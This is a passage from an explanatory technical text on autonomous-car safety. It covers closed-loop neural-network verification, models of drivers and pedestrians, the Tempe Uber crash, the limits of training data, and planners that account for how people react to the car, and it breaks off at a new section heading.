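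Each set is an over-approximation built on the previous one, so errors can accumulate quickly. Suppose a car starts within 1 m of the centre of its lane and the policy halves its offset $x$ at every step, so that the new offset is $x - 0.5x$. After ten steps the car is within 1 mm of the centre. But interval arithmetic treats the two $x$'s as unrelated, so $[-1,1] - [-0.5,0.5]$ becomes $[-1.5,1.5]$, and the range grows by half at every step. After ten steps it extends 58 m to each side, and the solver cannot prove that the car is still in its lane. Practical tools keep track of how the variables depend on each other, which slows this growth but requires more computation.

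Closed-loop verification needs a model of the surroundings because it depends on $F$ and $W$. These replace the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ but leave out the probabilities, so a movement is either in $W$ or it isn't. The car's part comes from measurements with a margin for error, but someone has to choose which human movements $W$ includes.

### A racing car in an empty corridor

An experiment at the University of Pennsylvania shows how much work a closed-loop proof takes and how it can fail on a real vehicle even when no people are involved. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, used a small autonomous racing car in corridors with right-angled turns. A neural network steered the car using distances measured by a lidar. The throttle stayed constant, which gave the car a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

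The researchers trained the networks by reinforcement learning in a model of the corridor. A network received 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. It also received a small penalty for sharp steering on the straights, partly because smooth steering is easier to verify. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The car's lidar produces 1,081 rays per scan, but the networks received only 21, 41 or 61 of them.

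The researchers tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm band in the middle of the corridor would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. They used a tool called Verisig and split the band into strips 0.5 cm wide, or narrower where the proof failed. The model calculates the rays from the car's position, so they didn't need to split the range of every ray as well. But near a corner, a small uncertainty in position can make it unclear which wall a ray will hit, and Verisig must follow each possibility separately.

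Verisig completed the proof for ten of the twelve networks with 21 rays. For one of the larger ones, the 40 strips took about 256 hours of computing, an average of more than six hours each, to cover seven seconds of driving. With 41 rays, Verisig handled only the smaller network, and even there the researchers stopped two of the 100 strips after 24 hours. It failed on both networks with 61 rays. The neural network took only about a tenth of the computing time, and the model of the car and its lidar took most of the rest.

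Ivanov and colleagues then put the 21-ray networks in the real car, ten runs for each network in two versions of the corridor. In one version they had covered most of the reflective surfaces, and in the other they left everything as it was. Adding up their results by whether the network had a proof gives:

| Networks | Safe runs, most reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
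| Ten with a proof | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two without a proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The proofs were valid, but they assumed that every ray measures the distance to a wall. A ray that hits a reflective surface can come back as if nothing were there. One verified network crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified corridor. The researchers saw similar crashes in simulation when they removed five rays near the turn, but they could not train a network that handled the fault.

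Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe driving when the corridor resembled the model. Results from the covered corridor support this only weakly, because the two networks without proofs did at least as well there as the verified ones. How hard a network was to verify may predict safe driving better than whether it was verified. Verisig verified all six networks trained with the TD3 algorithm using the widest strips, and these drove safely in 50 of 60 runs in the unmodified corridor. Most of the six trained with the other algorithm, DDPG, needed narrower strips or could not be verified at all, and the six drove safely in 22 of 60 runs. Networks that react erratically to small changes in their input are hard to verify, and they also seem to cope badly with faulty sensors.

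### Other road users in current benchmarks

Closed-loop tools have improved since then. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe 12 shared benchmarks and four tools, one of which extends α,β-CROWN to closed-loop problems. The benchmarks are agreed test problems, so their size isn't the limit of what the tools can handle. But Sasaki and colleagues write that existing methods cannot yet handle the very large networks in many real applications.

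The benchmark closest to ordinary driving is a cruise-control network for a car following another car. The network has five layers of 20 neurons, with fewer than 2,000 weights, and takes five inputs, including the gap between the cars and its own car's speed. The two cars start 79 to 100 m apart at 30 to 32 m/s. The lead car slows down, and the verification tools must prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next five seconds.

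In the benchmark, the lead driver always gives a constant braking command of 2 m/s², which is gentle compared with the 6 m/s² of an emergency stop. A successful proof therefore covers many starting positions and speeds but only this one behaviour by the lead driver, so it doesn't apply if that driver brakes hard for a child.

An aircraft benchmark in the same competition allows slightly more. A network advises a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another plane, which keeps to a constant horizontal course. When the network reports no conflict, the pilot may choose any of three vertical accelerations, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Proofs usually include people in this way, with somebody listing what they may do and the solver checking every combination. This works fairly well for a trained pilot responding to a fixed set of instructions, but much less well for a pedestrian.

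### Choosing which human movements to cover

Proofs about driving are easiest when the hazard stands still. Fulton and colleagues give the example of a car that must not pass a stop sign. It can brake at $b$ and accelerate at up to $A$, and it makes a new decision at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. A computer-checked proof shows that the car never passes the sign if it accelerates only when its distance $d$ from the sign satisfies

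$$2bd \ge v^2 + (A+b)(A\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon v)$$

and brakes otherwise. For a car that holds its speed, $A = 0$, and the condition reduces to $d \ge \varepsilon v + v^2/2b$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ s and the earlier figures for speed and braking, that is the familiar 21.7 m. The theorem holds for any number of decisions, so it avoids the growing sets of step-by-step methods. It concerns a simple written rule, though engineers can also use such a rule to restrict what a learned policy may do, as some runtime safety layers do.

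If an adult stands at a crossing in place of the sign, the proof needs a set of movements that person might make. Fulton and colleagues note that the model of other people can leave their choices open, but it must include everything a person might do.

The safest choice for $W$ would seem to be every movement that is physically possible. Suppose the car is 5 m long and passes the adult at a constant speed $v$. From the moment it can no longer stop in time until its rear bumper has gone past, it needs

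$$T = t + \frac{v}{2b} + \frac{L}{v}$$

where $t$ is the 0.5 s braking delay and $L$ is the length of the car. At 13.4 m/s this comes to 2.0 s. Slowing down helps at first, because the car can stop in a shorter distance, but a slower car also takes longer to get past. The minimum is 1.8 s, at 7.7 m/s (17 mph).

An adult at the kerb can step in front of the car in less than a second. If $W$ contains every possible movement, engineers cannot prove for any constant speed that the car will never hit the adult, so the car has to wait until the adult leaves. Someone running at 5 m/s covers 9 m in 1.8 s, so the car also could not pass anybody within 9 m of its path unless there was a barrier between them. If engineers settled for a weaker property, such as no contact above walking pace, the car could creep past people, but it would have to creep along most city streets.

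A useful proof therefore needs to cover a smaller set of pedestrian movements. Engineers could assume, for example, that nobody steps out when the car is less than two seconds away or still going past. At 13.4 m/s, the car covers 26.8 m in two seconds, which is more than its stopping distance. A policy that holds its speed and brakes hard as soon as somebody steps out will then always stop in time, and a solver could in principle prove this. But the proof holds only if people behave as assumed, and the adults most likely to be hit are those who step out when the assumption says they won't.

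In a NASA report, *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) warn that a violated assumption about the operating environment can invalidate a whole verification, and they ask developers to state every such assumption. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of checking robot policies in *No Free Checker*. They similarly found that formal methods can give strong guarantees, but only where the safety criteria, the estimates of the robot's situation and the assumed dynamics fit the real task.

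One alternative to guessing the set is to learn it. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) study cars in which a human driver and the software share control. From a psychological simulation of a driver, they derive a much simpler model with a finite number of states. They then model driving as a game between the software and this simplified driver, and a solver looks for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the model allows the driver to do.

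The guarantee holds if the human driver behaves as the simplified model describes. To test this, the researchers run the strategy against the full psychological simulation. If it fails, they propose refining the simplified model and trying again. They had not yet applied this refinement in their case study, and the process is not guaranteed to converge. Success would show that the simplified model resembles the simulated driver closely enough. Experiments with people would be needed to show whether the simulated driver resembles real ones, and pedestrians would need a separate model.

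A conditional proof can still be valuable, because it narrows down what remains to be measured. If the models of the car and its sensors are right, a collision can happen only when somebody does something outside $W$, so

$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(\text{someone moves outside } W)$$

In the two invented towns, the same theorem would limit the risk per encounter to about 1 in 100,000 in one and 1 in 1,000 in the other. Engineers have to estimate which town the car is in from observations of people, because the solver cannot determine it.

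## How models of drivers and pedestrians work, and where they fail

To estimate which town a car is in, engineers need a human model, which is any rule, equation or network that predicts what a driver, cyclist or pedestrian will do. The model stands in for the factor $P_{\text{people}}$ in the transition function. Engineers can write the model as a fixed rule, treat people as making noisy choices, build on theories from psychology, or train a neural network to predict everybody's path together. All four can predict routine behaviour reasonably well, but they fail in different ways when somebody does something unusual.

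### Rules for following a car

If the automated car brakes for the adult at the kerb, the driver behind has to brake too. The best-known model of that driver is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000). Its inputs are the driver's speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which the gap is closing. Its output is the driver's acceleration:

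$$\dot v = a\,(1 - f - g), \qquad f = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad g = (s^*/s)^2$$

$$s^* = s_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a minimum gap $s_0$, the distance the driver covers in $T$ seconds, and an allowance for closing in on the vehicle ahead. The exponent $\delta$ is usually 4. On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes and the driver speeds up towards $v_0$. When the actual gap is much smaller than $s^*$, that term dominates and the driver brakes.

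Suppose a driver with $v_0$ = 15 m/s, $T$ = 1.5 s, $s_0$ = 2 m, $a$ = 1 m/s² and $b$ = 2 m/s² is travelling at 13.4 m/s, 20 m behind the automated car. If the automated car has slowed to 8 m/s, the desired gap is 47.7 m and the driver brakes at 5.3 m/s². If it has already stopped, the desired gap is 85.6 m and the equation gives braking of 18 m/s². That is about twice what tyres can achieve on a dry road, although 4.5 m/s² would be enough to stop within the 20 m.

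The IDM avoids collisions by overreacting in this way and by having no reaction time. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* that the model stays free of collisions only while the braking it requires is physically possible. They also conclude that any car-following model designed never to crash is unsuitable for evaluating safety. If a policy stops at every occupied kerb, a simulation full of IDM drivers would show hardly any rear-end collisions, even though some real drivers behind it would be looking at a phone.

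The equation can also produce unrealistic results. If a car is standing 1 m behind another, which is half the minimum gap, the IDM gives an acceleration of −3 m/s² and the car starts to reverse. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (2021) identifies starting conditions that lead to negative speeds, and others in which the speed tends to minus infinity within a finite time. Forbidding negative speeds is an easy fix, but it has drawbacks.

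These faults matter less for explaining traffic jams, the model's original purpose, because a jam depends on what many drivers do on average. Treiber and colleagues reproduced the main patterns of congestion on stretches of German freeway up to 13 km long, using only the traffic measured at the two ends and adjusting one parameter, $T$. But a collision usually depends on what one or two people do, and Rahmani and colleagues say that rule-based models struggle to reproduce how much individuals vary, though they capture important aggregate patterns.

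### Choice with noise

The IDM doesn't cover an adult deciding whether to cross. A popular model for such decisions assumes that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes don't. This noisily rational model needs a list of possible actions and a value $Q(x,u)$ for each action $u$ in the person's situation $x$. It then outputs a probability for each action:

$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

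The parameter $\beta$ determines how reliably the person picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1.

Suppose the adult at the kerb can either wait or cross in front of the car, and that crossing is worth 1 unit less than waiting. Then

$$P(\text{cross}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}}$$

which is 0.27 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.0067 at $\beta = 5$. One parameter makes a fortyfold difference to the risk. In the invented town where one adult in 1,000 steps out, $\beta$ would be 6.9, and in the town where one in 100,000 does, it would be 11.5.

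Small errors in the values also matter a great deal, because the formula depends only on $\beta$ times the difference in value. At $\beta = 6.9$, if crossing is worth 0.8 units less than waiting, rather than 1 unit less, the predicted rate of stepping out is four times as high. Engineers mostly observe easy decisions, such as crossing an empty road, and rely on an exponential curve to extrapolate to the rare adult who crosses in front of a car.

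The predictions for the same adult also depend on how engineers set up the choice. If they split "cross" into "walk across" and "run across", with equal values, the probability of crossing at $\beta = 5$ nearly doubles, from 0.7% to 1.3%. If the simulated adult makes a new decision five times a second, the chance of stepping out at some point in the 1.6 s before the car arrives rises from 0.7% to 5%.

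Engineers either learn the values from recordings of people or write them by hand. Either way, the values can reflect only the considerations that the model includes. Somebody who steps into the road to avoid a puddle has a good reason, but a model that doesn't include puddles treats the movement as a mistake.

### Updating confidence in the model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, found a good use for this weakness. They treat $\beta$ as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person, and not as a fact about how rational the person is. The software keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of several values and updates it with Bayes' rule after every observed action:

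$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x;\beta')\, b(\beta')}$$

At the crossing, suppose the software starts with even odds on $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 5$. If the adult steps out, the probability of $\beta = 1$ becomes

$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.5}{0.27 \times 0.5 + 0.0067 \times 0.5} \approx 0.98$$

A single step has almost ruled out the confident version of the model, so the software now predicts a much wider range of movements for this person, and the car leaves more room.

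Observing the adult wait also changes the probability of $\beta = 1$. One such observation lowers it from 0.5 to 0.42, and ten in a row lower it to 0.04. If the adult then steps out, it rises only to 0.65. A long wait therefore makes the software slower to detect that its model has failed. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the probabilities back towards equal between observations, so that older evidence counts for less.

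The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew across the same space. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone's software didn't know about. When the software updated $\beta$, the drone almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its destination sooner than with $\beta$ fixed at either a high or a low value. In another set-up, people walked to a destination missing from the software's list. The drone came about equally close to them with every method, but updating $\beta$ saved several seconds.

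The drone flew at no more than 0.25 m/s, while the car at the crossing travels more than fifty times as fast. By the time the adult's first step shows that the model is wrong, the car may be less than 21.7 m away, too close to stop. Updating is more useful when somebody does something unusual well before reaching the road, such as changing direction twice on the pavement.

The drone's planner also accepted a collision probability of up to 1%, which would be far too high for a car. It treated the risk of a whole flight path as equal to the risk at the path's most dangerous moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on the drone to replan as new observations arrive. Their model also assumes that people don't react to the robot, so it cannot represent an adult who steps out because a car is slowing down.

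### Hesitation and persuasion at the kerb

Drivers and pedestrians do react to each other, and Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, set out to explain how. Most researchers begin with a set of recordings and fit a model to it. Markkula and colleagues began with five things that people are known to do:

- Drivers speed up to discourage a pedestrian from going first.
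- Drivers brake more than they need to and stop short of the crossing, which encourages the pedestrian to go.
- Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a car that is giving way.
- They also hesitate before crossing in front of a car that isn't.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a car that is giving way has completely stopped.

In the simplest version of the model, drivers and pedestrians weighed progress against discomfort and the danger of a collision, looking only half a second ahead. This version reproduced two of the five behaviours, hesitation in front of a car that gives way and the early start. The researchers tried adding theories from different branches of psychology until one version reproduced all five.

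In that version, each simulated person knows their own movement exactly but sees the other's position with some error. The person combines successive observations into an estimate of the other's position and speed. For every possible change in their own speed, they estimate how good the outcome would be if they went first or second, and which order the other person would then prefer. Evidence for a change builds up gradually, and the person makes the change once the evidence passes a threshold. The model outputs the resulting sequence of speed changes.

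A driver who has already slowed enough to give way gains only indirectly from braking harder and stopping short. The harder braking makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, who then goes sooner, so the driver waits less. The simulated driver stops short only when the model looks further ahead and includes the effect of braking on the pedestrian.

Pedestrians hesitate for a different reason when a car isn't giving way. They might misjudge its arrival time by the same amount in either direction, but they risk being hit only if it comes earlier than expected, so slowing down is a sensible response to the uncertainty.

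Markkula and colleagues then tested the model on new data. In a virtual-reality experiment, 60 people made 7,200 decisions about crossing in front of approaching cars. When a car gave way, some crossed early and others waited until it had nearly stopped. Only versions of the model that combined successive glimpses and accumulated evidence predicted both behaviours. In a second experiment, 32 pairs of people met a total of 1,280 times as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators. The model predicted well how timing and the presence of a zebra crossing affected who went first.

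This is impressive because the researchers had not fitted the model to either experiment, but they had kept only settings that reproduced the behaviours they wanted and discarded those in which the simulated people tended to get stuck. The model's drivers also speed up less than real drivers do when trying to go first. Both experiments used virtual cars that could not hurt anyone, so they provide little evidence about people who misjudge a real one. Markkula and colleagues say their scenarios cover only a small part of what happens in traffic, and even one driver and one pedestrian required a complicated model.

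### Surprise and the attentive driver

Models from psychology can also estimate how quickly a driver will respond to danger. Engineers have traditionally used a fixed reaction time, such as 1.25 s for a brake light ahead. But in four simulator studies in which the car in front braked unexpectedly, the average response time ranged from 1.04 s to 3.16 s. People responded faster when the situation was more urgent.

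Researchers at Waymo instead measure response time from the moment something violates the driver's expectations. A common measure of surprise is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the driver had given to what happened. An adult stepping out scores 5.0 if the driver put the chance at 0.0067, but 1.3 if the driver put it at 0.27. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes that developers use such measures both to evaluate automated cars and in the software that drives them.

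To turn the idea into a response time, the researchers used SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 people in their daily driving. They examined 60 crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was closing in on a vehicle ahead. They kept 36, mainly by dropping drivers who had looked away, never responded or were drowsy. In each video they marked when the first surprising evidence appeared and when it had become clear that the gap was closing. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. A straight line fitted to the 36 events gives

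$$\text{response time} = 0.63 + 0.47 \times \text{ramp-up time}$$

in seconds. The fit is fairly loose, with a correlation of 0.55. When the researchers applied it to the four simulator studies, it explained 62% of the variation in their average response times.

Suppose a human driver replaces the automated car at the crossing, and an adult starts walking towards the lane from 1 m away at 1.4 m/s. If the danger becomes clear when the adult enters the lane, the ramp-up time is 0.7 s and the response time is 0.97 s. A driver who then brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 27.9 m, compared with 21.7 m for the automated car. This is only an illustration, because the equation comes from 36 events in which drivers were following other vehicles, not responding to pedestrians.

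Waymo combined its response model with a model of braking and swerving to create NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired human driver with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes how the company used NIEON to judge its own software. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with its software and then with NIEON. *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, the study behind the comparison, covered 16 conflicts. The software prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%. NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

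NIEON is a demanding benchmark for emergency responses. It models a driver who never glances at a phone or gets tired, and Waymo says no such human driver exists. Software that matches it responds to a conflict about as well as an attentive person would, provided the response model is right for that kind of conflict. But the difference between 12 and 10 is two simulated crashes, too few to establish how much better the software was. Waymo chose both the benchmark and the software under test, and it says the study was not meant to set exact requirements for an automated car.

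NIEON can't be a benchmark for good driving as a whole, because it models only how a driver responds once a conflict exists. A careful driver approaching a kerb where people are standing may slow down early and never have to brake hard, and comparing emergency responses doesn't measure that. NIEON also doesn't predict how often adults will step into the road, since it doesn't model pedestrians.

### Networks that predict everybody at once

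Neural networks can learn from recordings how the movements of many road users depend on one another. The inputs are usually each road user's position, speed, size and type over the last few seconds, along with the lanes, speed limits and traffic lights. The network turns each of these into a list of numbers. It then combines the lists using attention, which lets it give some road users more weight than others when predicting what one of them will do. The output is a set of possible futures, each with a path for every road user.

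Predicting the paths jointly avoids assigning high probability to combinations that rarely happen. Suppose that the car goes first in half of all recordings at a crossing, and the pedestrian goes first in the other half. A network that predicts each of them separately gives each a 50% chance of going first. Treating the two predictions as independent gives a 25% chance that both go at once and a 25% chance that both wait. A joint network can learn that one nearly always waits for the other.

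Engineers use similar networks to plan the automated car's own path. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes one that starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a path, so different noise can lead to different manoeuvres. Its attention gives less weight to distant objects, which reduces the influence of many irrelevant ones. But the nearest objects aren't always the most important, since a child running towards the road 30 m ahead matters more than a parked van alongside. The paper criticises an earlier planner for considering only a fixed number of the nearest vehicles, which can leave out an important one further away.

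It also warns that recordings contain few scenes in which road users have to negotiate. A network trained only to copy the recorded behavior can learn a biased model of how people interact. Networks that predict what other people will do learn from the same kind of recordings, so they are likely to have the same problem.

Each recording shows only one outcome, so a network can also predict accurately that a car will slow and an adult will cross, even if it hasn't learned which movement causes the other.

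### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 s before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, so she was then roughly 110 m away. With the delay and braking assumed for the crossing example, a car can stop from that speed in 42 m.

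But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The NTSB found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road while she was looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

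Leaving an action off a model's list is worse than giving it too low a probability. A noisily rational model gives every action on its list at least a small probability, which new observations can raise. If engineers leave an action off the list, its probability is zero and Bayes' rule cannot raise it. If the list omits crossing outside a crosswalk, for example, more recordings of people using crosswalks will not correct the mistake.

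### Why more recordings don't remove the error

If one in 1,000 adults who look alike at the kerb steps out, more recordings will bring the model's estimate of that risk closer to one in 1,000, but they won't reveal which adult intends to step out.

An average can also be badly wrong for particular groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person in 100 at a kerb is a small child, and that one such child in 20 runs out into the road, compared with one adult in 10,000. Overall, about one person in 1,700 runs out. A model that predicts this rate for everybody overestimates the chance that an adult will run out, and underestimates the chance that a child will by a factor of more than 80.

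A model can treat children separately only if it has enough examples of them. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of research on protecting people outside cars, reports that data sets still contain too few children, elderly people and users of small vehicles such as scooters. Software may therefore fail to detect them or miss how differently they move. The same is presumably true of wheelchair users and drunk people. The review adds that dangerous situations are rare and hard to record in large numbers. Recordings of children in such situations must be rarer still.

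The data sets can be too small to capture rare behaviour. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) uses inD, a collection of drone recordings from four junctions without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany. It contains about ten hours of traffic and 13,599 road users. Even if all of them were pedestrians at a kerb, something that one person in 1,000 does would appear about 14 times, and something that one in 100,000 does would probably not appear at all.

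A model trained on recordings from one place can also make wrong predictions about another. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) points out that the usual pedestrian data sets come from streets with signals and marked crossings. It introduces recordings from more chaotic traffic and compares two similar encounters. The car gives way to the pedestrian in the older data, but the pedestrian waits for the car in the new data. A model trained on only one kind of street could wrongly predict who goes first on the other.

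The way researchers score predictions can hide all of these errors. A common score is the average distance between people's predicted and actual positions. If one of 1,000 adults at a kerb walks into the road and is 4.2 m away after three seconds, a model that predicts everybody will stay put has an average error of 4.2 mm. A second model that predicts that adult's path perfectly but is 1 cm off for all the others has an average error of 10 mm. The first model gets the better score, although only the second could have helped the car avoid a collision.

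Markkula and colleagues argue that training a network to minimise its distance from recorded paths doesn't guarantee that it will interact as people do. They suggest checking for specific behaviours, such as hesitation. Researchers could also report a model's error separately for people who stepped out unexpectedly, although ten hours of recordings may contain too few such cases for a reliable figure.

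## How people change their behaviour around automated cars

A model of human behaviour describes how people behaved around the cars in its training data. If a company then puts a different driving policy on the road, the same people may behave differently, making the model's predictions worse even though the model has not changed.

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots affect each other. It covers factory arms, drones and household robots as well as cars, and draws on psychology, control engineering and game theory. Researchers want to know what people infer from a robot's movements, how they respond, and how their responses change as they get used to the robot.

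Much of the evidence comes from controlled studies in driving simulators or virtual reality, where researchers decide exactly what the car does and can repeat the same encounter many times. But participants who make a mistake lose only points, and the groups are often small and young. One of the driving studies below had eight participants, aged 21 to 26.

Disguised-driver experiments test people's reactions on real streets. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, so the car appeared to be empty to people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The experiment shows how people react to an empty seat, but not how they react to a learned policy, because a person was still making the car's decisions.

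Field observation studies real driverless cars on ordinary streets, where the researcher cannot control the conditions. If pedestrians step out more often in front of robotaxis than in front of other cars, this may simply be because robotaxis operate in the busiest districts.

### Data that depend on the policy

Let $D(\pi)$ be the probability distribution of what people do once they are used to policy $\pi$. Suppose a company records people while its cars drive with an old policy $\pi_0$, then uses the recordings to test a new policy $\pi_1$. The test estimates

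$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim D(\pi_0)}\left[\text{harm}(\pi_1, h)\right]$$

where $h$ is what people do. But the harm that bystanders will face is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim D(\pi_1)}\left[\text{harm}(\pi_1, h)\right]$$

The two can differ for two reasons. Within one encounter, an adult may wait because the car isn't slowing down. A human model can represent this if the car's speed is one of its inputs. Over many encounters, people also form expectations, which they already have when the next car appears. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, therefore write a person's next action as a function of everything that has happened so far:

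$$a_H^t = \pi_H\left(s^{0:t},\, a_R^{0:t-1},\, a_H^{0:t-1},\, \theta_H\right)$$

The inputs are every state up to now, every earlier action by the robot and the person, and the person's own preferences $\theta_H$. No recording contains this history for a policy that has never been on the road. Rahmani and colleagues call part of the problem "counterfactual validity under intervention", meaning whether simulated people still behave realistically when the car does something the recorded car didn't do. They list it among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation did not fully address.

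A policy can produce the evidence that supports it. Under the made-up reward for the crossing with a collision penalty of 10,000, pressing on scores better if fewer than about one adult in 10,000 steps out. In the invented town where one in 100,000 does, training on local data favours pressing on, and people keep waiting. In the town where people are used to cars giving way, one in 1,000 steps out, so training favours giving way, and people keep stepping out. Engineers in both towns would find that their data support their policy, but neither data set shows what would happen if the town's cars switched to the other policy.

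An automated car's own driving can also cause it to misjudge a particular person. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulation in which an automated car blocked a driver who wanted to go faster. When the car only observed, it mistakenly estimated that the driver preferred 19.86 m/s, which was the car's own speed, and its confidence in that estimate grew as it collected more data. The car corrected the error by deliberately slowing down and observing how the driver responded.

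### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies robots that move through crowds. If the software predicts people's paths without accounting for how they will respond to the robot, a dense enough crowd makes every way forward look unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements, which the paper calls the freezing robot problem.

Suppose the car has stopped at the crossing and people are arriving at the kerb two seconds apart. The car must move 8 m to get its rear bumper clear, which takes 2.8 s at an acceleration of 2 m/s². If the software is written to assume that everybody will walk straight out whatever the car does, the car never gets a long enough gap. Predicting to the centimetre where each person would walk if the car stayed put wouldn't help. A human driver would creep forward until somebody waited.

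Uncertainty about each pedestrian can make the software greatly overestimate the chance that someone in a crowd will step out. If it assigns each of 20 people near the kerb a 1% chance of stepping out while the car passes, it will calculate an 18% chance that at least one will. But if nearly all of them would hold back for a moving car, the true figure might be one in 10,000 each. The chance that anyone steps out would then be 0.2%, about a ninetieth of the software's estimate. Even 0.2% is far too high for a car that can't stop in time, and it applies only as long as people do hold back.

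### Planning on people's reactions

To avoid freezing, a planner can include people's reactions in its calculations. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, did this for one automated car and one human driver. Let $x_0$ be the starting state, $u_R$ the automated car's actions over the next few moments, and $u_H$ the driver's. The planner solves one optimisation problem inside another:

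$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)$$

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big)$$

The automated car uses the first line to predict the driver's best response to a given plan, and the second to choose the plan whose predicted response is best for the car. Game theorists call this a leader–follower or Stackelberg game. The car carries out the first step of the plan, then solves the whole problem again.

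$R_R$ is the automated car's reward and $R_H$ is the human driver's. The researchers estimated $R_H$ by inverse reinforcement learning, recording driving in a simulator and looking for a reward that this driving would nearly maximise.

To improve a plan, the software calculates how the car's reward changes with its actions:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

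A planner that treats other drivers as moving obstacles uses only the first term. The second term measures what the car gains by changing what the driver does. At the driver's best response, a small change in $u_H$ makes no difference to $R_H$. Differentiating this condition gives the remaining factor:

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

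For a toy example, let $h$ be the driver's speed in m/s, $r$ how far the automated car has nudged into the driver's lane, and $-(h-10)^2 - 2rh$ the driver's reward. The driver's best speed is then $10 - r$. Its derivative with respect to $r$ is −1, so each unit of nudging slows the driver by 1 m/s. If the car's reward is higher when the driver slows down, the planner will nudge.

The planner produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to get them to move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first.

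*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes a test of all three effects with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. Compared with a car whose reward covered only its own speed and safety, the influence-aware car made drivers slower ($F(1,160) = 228.54$), shifted them towards the intended lane ($F(2,227) = 55.58$), and made them go first more often ($\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$), with $p < 0.0001$ for each. These statistics don't measure how large the effects would be on a real road, and all the observations came from the same ten people. The drivers' responses also did not match the model exactly.

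Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, accept that treating people as moving obstacles is physically safe, but object that it makes a car defensive and hard to understand. A car that considers its effect on people can behave in different ways, depending on its reward. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), a selfish simulated car accelerates into a small gap and makes the driver behind brake. A courteous one, whose reward penalises inconvenience to that driver, slows down and merges behind.

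### When the assumed reaction is wrong

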